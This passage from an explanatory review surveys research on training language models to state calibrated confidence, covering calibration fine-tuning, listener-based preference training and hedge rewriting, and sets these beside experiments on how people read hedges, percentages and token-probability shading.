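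The proof is about the loss, and a model may be unable to reach its minimum. A model that couldn't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones would get its lowest achievable loss by stating its average accuracy every time, like the forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain every day.

Li and colleagues trained three small open models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and also tested them on four other question sets.

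| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | Average ECE on the four other sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Two of the three models became well calibrated, or nearly so, on the kind of question they had trained on. Qwen did not, and all three were still noticeably miscalibrated on other kinds. Models that had trained only on percentages also ranked their answers better than the untrained models when asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence.

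Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, built explicit confidence targets for training. They asked GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B each training question several times and converted the agreement among the answers into a probability, based on how often answers with similar agreement were correct. If a model gives the same answer seven times out of ten, and answers with that much agreement are right 55% of the time, the model trains on that answer with a confidence of 0.55, plus a little noise so that it doesn't memorise a few fixed values. The repeated sampling happens only during training.

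Before training, both models mostly stated a confidence of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. On new questions from the subjects it had trained on, GPT-4.1 mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUC rose by 0.17, while its accuracy hardly changed. The fall in ECE was so large partly because the model was poorly calibrated before training. On GSM8K's school maths problems, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. With stated confidence near 0.9, an ECE of 0.75 means the model got only about 10% to 20% of the problems right, presumably because it had to answer without working them out.

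Trivia questions are a fairer test of what training can achieve. Steyvers and Peters report an ECE of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.83 for the trained GPT-4.1 mini on TriviaQA. GPT-4o mini's P(True) scores reached a similar AUC, 0.85, on questions from the same collection, so stated confidence can separate correct from incorrect answers about as well as token probabilities can.

The gains were smaller on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions, which weren't in the training data. They also didn't reliably carry over to a second task, in which the model picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on that task didn't reliably improve the stated numbers either. If training had given the models better access to a single internal sense of confidence, both tasks should have improved. It seems to have taught something closer to a skill at one kind of report,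 although training on both tasks together gave broader gains.

Neither study shows that readers would use the numbers well. The next method put the reader into the training.

### Training against a simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a language model on how a listener judges its answers. One model, the speaker, wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, estimated the probability that it would accept each answer. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew. Because it had difficulty doing this, they deleted the answer itself from the text so that it had to judge by the phrasing.

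They then ranked the speaker's answers to the same question by what happened to them:

- best, a right answer that the listener accepts or a wrong answer that it rejects
- next, a right answer that it rejects
- worst, a wrong answer that it accepts

The training used about 14,000 pairs of better and worse answers in direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Ordinary preference training seems to penalise hedges wherever they occur, but this training rewards hedging on wrong answers and penalises it only on right ones.

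Training with the simulated listener raised Mistral 7B's AUC from 0.54 to 0.74, while training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58. The model trained with the listener also began declining to answer about a quarter of the questions, although none of its training examples showed this behavior.

The test with people was small. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions. The researchers presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a game and excluded questions to which the worker already knew the answer.

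| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that readers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers that readers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

These counts, treated as yes-or-no ratings, give an AUC of 0.54 before training and 0.70 after it, about the same as the best results from the matched-hedging simulation. But this time people read the answers as the model wrote them, and this is the best direct evidence that a trained model can help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. However, five readers are too few to represent chatbot users, the model was small and dates from 2023, and some of the rejected answers were probably statements that the model didn't know, which no reader would accept.

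The training also made the model more emphatic when it was right. When asked what month the attack on Pearl Harbor occurred in, it stated 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this off-putting. A more serious risk is that the training rewards whatever makes a listener accept a right answer, including added detail. Readers can't check that detail any better than they could in the Irvine experiments.

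### Rewriting the hedges afterwards

A developer who can't retrain a model can edit its answers instead. Different readers attach different probabilities to the same wording, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents an answer by a Beta distribution over the probabilities that readers might infer, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average inferred probability is $\mu=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means that readers agree more closely.

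The software corrects the average using questions with known answers:

$$\log\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'}=b+w\,\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers and $\mu'$ is the corrected average. Li and Steyvers used an equation of the same form to describe how people learned, by trial and error, to adjust for a badly calibrated AI. The software makes this kind of adjustment in advance.

Suppose an answer has $\alpha=8$ and $\beta=2$, so that readers on average give it an 80% chance of being right, but answers that sound like this are right half the time. The correction moves the average to 0.5 and keeps $\alpha+\beta$ at 10, which gives $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=5$. The software searches a prepared list for the hedges whose distributions are closest to this one, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. The process can also start from token probabilities instead of the wording,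 which would make it a finer version of the three-hedge rule.

Across five open models and three question sets, the method improved calibration by up to 58%. But language models stood in for human readers, both in building the list of hedges and in scoring the rewritten answers, so whether people would read the answers the same way is untested.

### "I'm not sure, but" on medical questions

Most of the evidence about people comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the confidence signals themselves. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine, which were adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

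One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). They chose the hedged answers at random, so readers could not use a hedge to judge whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
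|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer same as the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Even random hedges can make people more accurate if they lead them to check a better source. Participants in this study could check the AI's answers, unlike those in the Irvine experiments, where altered explanations did not improve participants' own answers. A hedge made people somewhat less likely to rely on the AI's answer, and those in the first-person group did their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of plain ones.

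For the same reason, the group without AI did best. Nearly all of them searched the web, while only about a fifth of the people who saw unhedged answers said they had. On questions the AI got wrong, 65% of the group without AI found the right answer, compared with 33% of those who saw its unhedged answers.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges in agreement and accuracy. When the researchers compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the system. Contrary to the conclusion, agreement within each group fell more with impersonal hedges (from 85% for plain answers to 71% for hedged ones) than with first-person hedges (from 80% to 73%).

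### Showing readers the token probabilities

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* comes closest to handing readers the model's token probabilities directly. Its 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw each word shaded red according to how improbable the model had found it. As mentioned above, people agreed with the AI more often when they saw the shading. They did so for right and wrong answers alike:

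| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% |
| One stated score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| A stated score for each step of the argument | 82% | 52% |
| Shading by token probability | 89% | 57% |

Users told right answers from wrong ones with 66% accuracy without a confidence display and 62% to 65% accuracy with one, and the differences were not significant.

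The shading probably failed because it showed the probability of each word, not the model's confidence in its answer. A false statement can consist entirely of probable words, so a wrong answer with little red on it can look reassuring. The stated scores had a different weakness, since untrained models tend to overstate their confidence, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which the scores were good. The experiment therefore doesn't show how readers would do with scores as good as those from a trained model.

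Showing confidence separately for each part of an answer may still be worthwhile with a better signal. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which programmers finished faster when the software highlighted the code they would probably have to edit.

### One screenshot, 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, ran the largest of these tests in June 2025, with US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot for at least 30 seconds. It showed a question and either a right or a wrong answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a short physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

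Below the answer, some people saw a label saying high or low confidence, the same label in a prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw icons for sources, or sources with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". A control group saw only the answer. The displayed confidence did not depend on whether the answer was right.

| Group | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
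| High-confidence signal | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence signal | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.78 |
| Wrong answer | 3.63 |

The signal moved ratings by about 4% of the length of the scale. Correctness moved them by about the same amount, even though one of the wrong answers told people to water a snake plant every day. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the difference between right and wrong answers corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, lower than the 0.59 for the Irvine participants who read default explanations on exam questions.

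People who saw the plain label or the source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than those who saw a percentage. After the researchers told everyone whether the answer was right, this effect vanished, and the difference in trust between right and wrong answers became very large. People use a confidence signal to guess whether an answer is right, so they no longer need it once they know. In ordinary use they aren't told, so this result doesn't count against the indicators.

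The team had also interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about what a confidence figure would mean to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Someone who thinks 85% confidence means the answer has already been checked has less reason to verify it than someone who expects 15 of every 100 such answers to be wrong.

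Verbal hedges may be less ambiguous. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system sounded unsure, 102 of 186 said it couldn't answer that particular question, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users in May 2025, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a health question. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways they checked its answers, well behind looking things up online.

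### Why the effects were so much smaller than in the Irvine experiments

In the Irvine preprint, "not sure" explanations got ratings about 25 points lower than default ones on a 100-point scale. The difference between the high and low signals in the screenshot experiment would be about 4 points on the same scale.

The source of the confidence signals can't explain this. Warren and colleagues made up their signals, but the hedges in the Irvine Experiment 2 were also unrelated to the model's confidence, and they still changed ratings a great deal. Signals that follow the model's confidence help readers rank answers, but there is no reason they would make any single hedge more persuasive.

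The topics don't explain it well either. If people had ignored the signal because they relied on what they knew about house plants or physics, they would have rated the right answers well above the wrong ones, and they didn't. Some may have had fixed views about a whole topic, since people rated medical answers lower than the others whether right or wrong.

The rating scale probably accounts for some of the difference, because "accurate" on a five-point scale covers a wide range of probabilities. But Kim and colleagues also used a five-point scale, and confidence in the AI was 0.44 points lower for answers with a first-person hedge than for plain ones in the same group. This is about three times the effect in the screenshot experiment, even though that experiment compared two opposite signals.

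Participants in the Irvine and Kim experiments saw hedged and unhedged answers, or differently hedged ones, one after another, so each hedge stood out against the rest. Someone who sees one screenshot marked "low confidence" doesn't know how often the chatbot marks its answers that way. The REL-A.I. experiments fit this explanation, since the same phrase meant less when it came from an agent that sometimes sounded surer. Having to make a decision may also matter, since participants in the medical experiment had to submit an answer, while those who saw the screenshot only gave an opinion of it.

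Prominence seems less important, because the bubble did no better than the plain label. The effect of high versus low confidence also didn't differ detectably between labels, percentages and sentences.

If repetition is the main reason the results differ, the screenshot result applies to a user's first encounter with a confidence signal, and the Irvine result is closer to what happens when someone reads many answers in one sitting. Most real use probably falls between the two. Repetition is the most likely explanation, but it isn't established, because no experiment has varied the number of answers while keeping everything else the same.

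### What hedging costs

A hedge on a right answer can lead someone to reject it. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong. These are the shares of final answers that were right:

| | AI right, plain | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, plain | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
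| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

From these figures one can work out when a hedge is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI's answer is right. A first-person hedge changes the reader's chance of ending up with the right answer by

$$8.4\,(1-p)-3.0\,p$$

percentage points, which is positive when $p$ is below about 0.74. For the impersonal hedge the limit is about 0.57. The estimates behind these limits are imprecise, and they apply only where people can look things up. Still, they explain why a hedge on every answer is a bad policy for a good model. With a model that is right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would make readers slightly less accurate, by about 2 points. The first limit is also close to the upper threshold of 0.75 in the matching rule for GPT-3.5, which the Irvine researchers had fitted to entirely different data.

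Other signals have a similar drawback. According to Warren and colleagues, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people follow wrong answers less often but also reject right ones more often.

Hedging can also put users off, which matters to developers. In the medical experiment, the group shown first-person hedges was nearly as accurate as the people who had no AI, but was the least keen to use the system. One participant called the system "very non-committal". A company that measures success by how many users return could see a drop immediately, but would have much more trouble counting the errors that hedging helped people avoid.

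However, a model that sounds sure and is wrong can lose users' trust. One interviewee, asked to imagine this, said "I'll be very mad" and would probably stop using AI. In the screenshot experiment, trust fell after the reveal by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one, averaged over right and wrong answers. Part of that difference arose because high-confidence signals had raised trust to begin with, so it had further to fall.

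Warren and colleagues also report that trust fell more after a confident error than after a right answer marked as doubtful, and suggest that developers should err on the side of caution. But errors lowered trust by 1.42 points on average and right answers raised it by 0.45, regardless of the confidence shown, so this comparison mostly measures the effect of being wrong. The Marvin game is better evidence for the same advice, because confident errors did lasting damage to players' choices while needless hedges did almost none.
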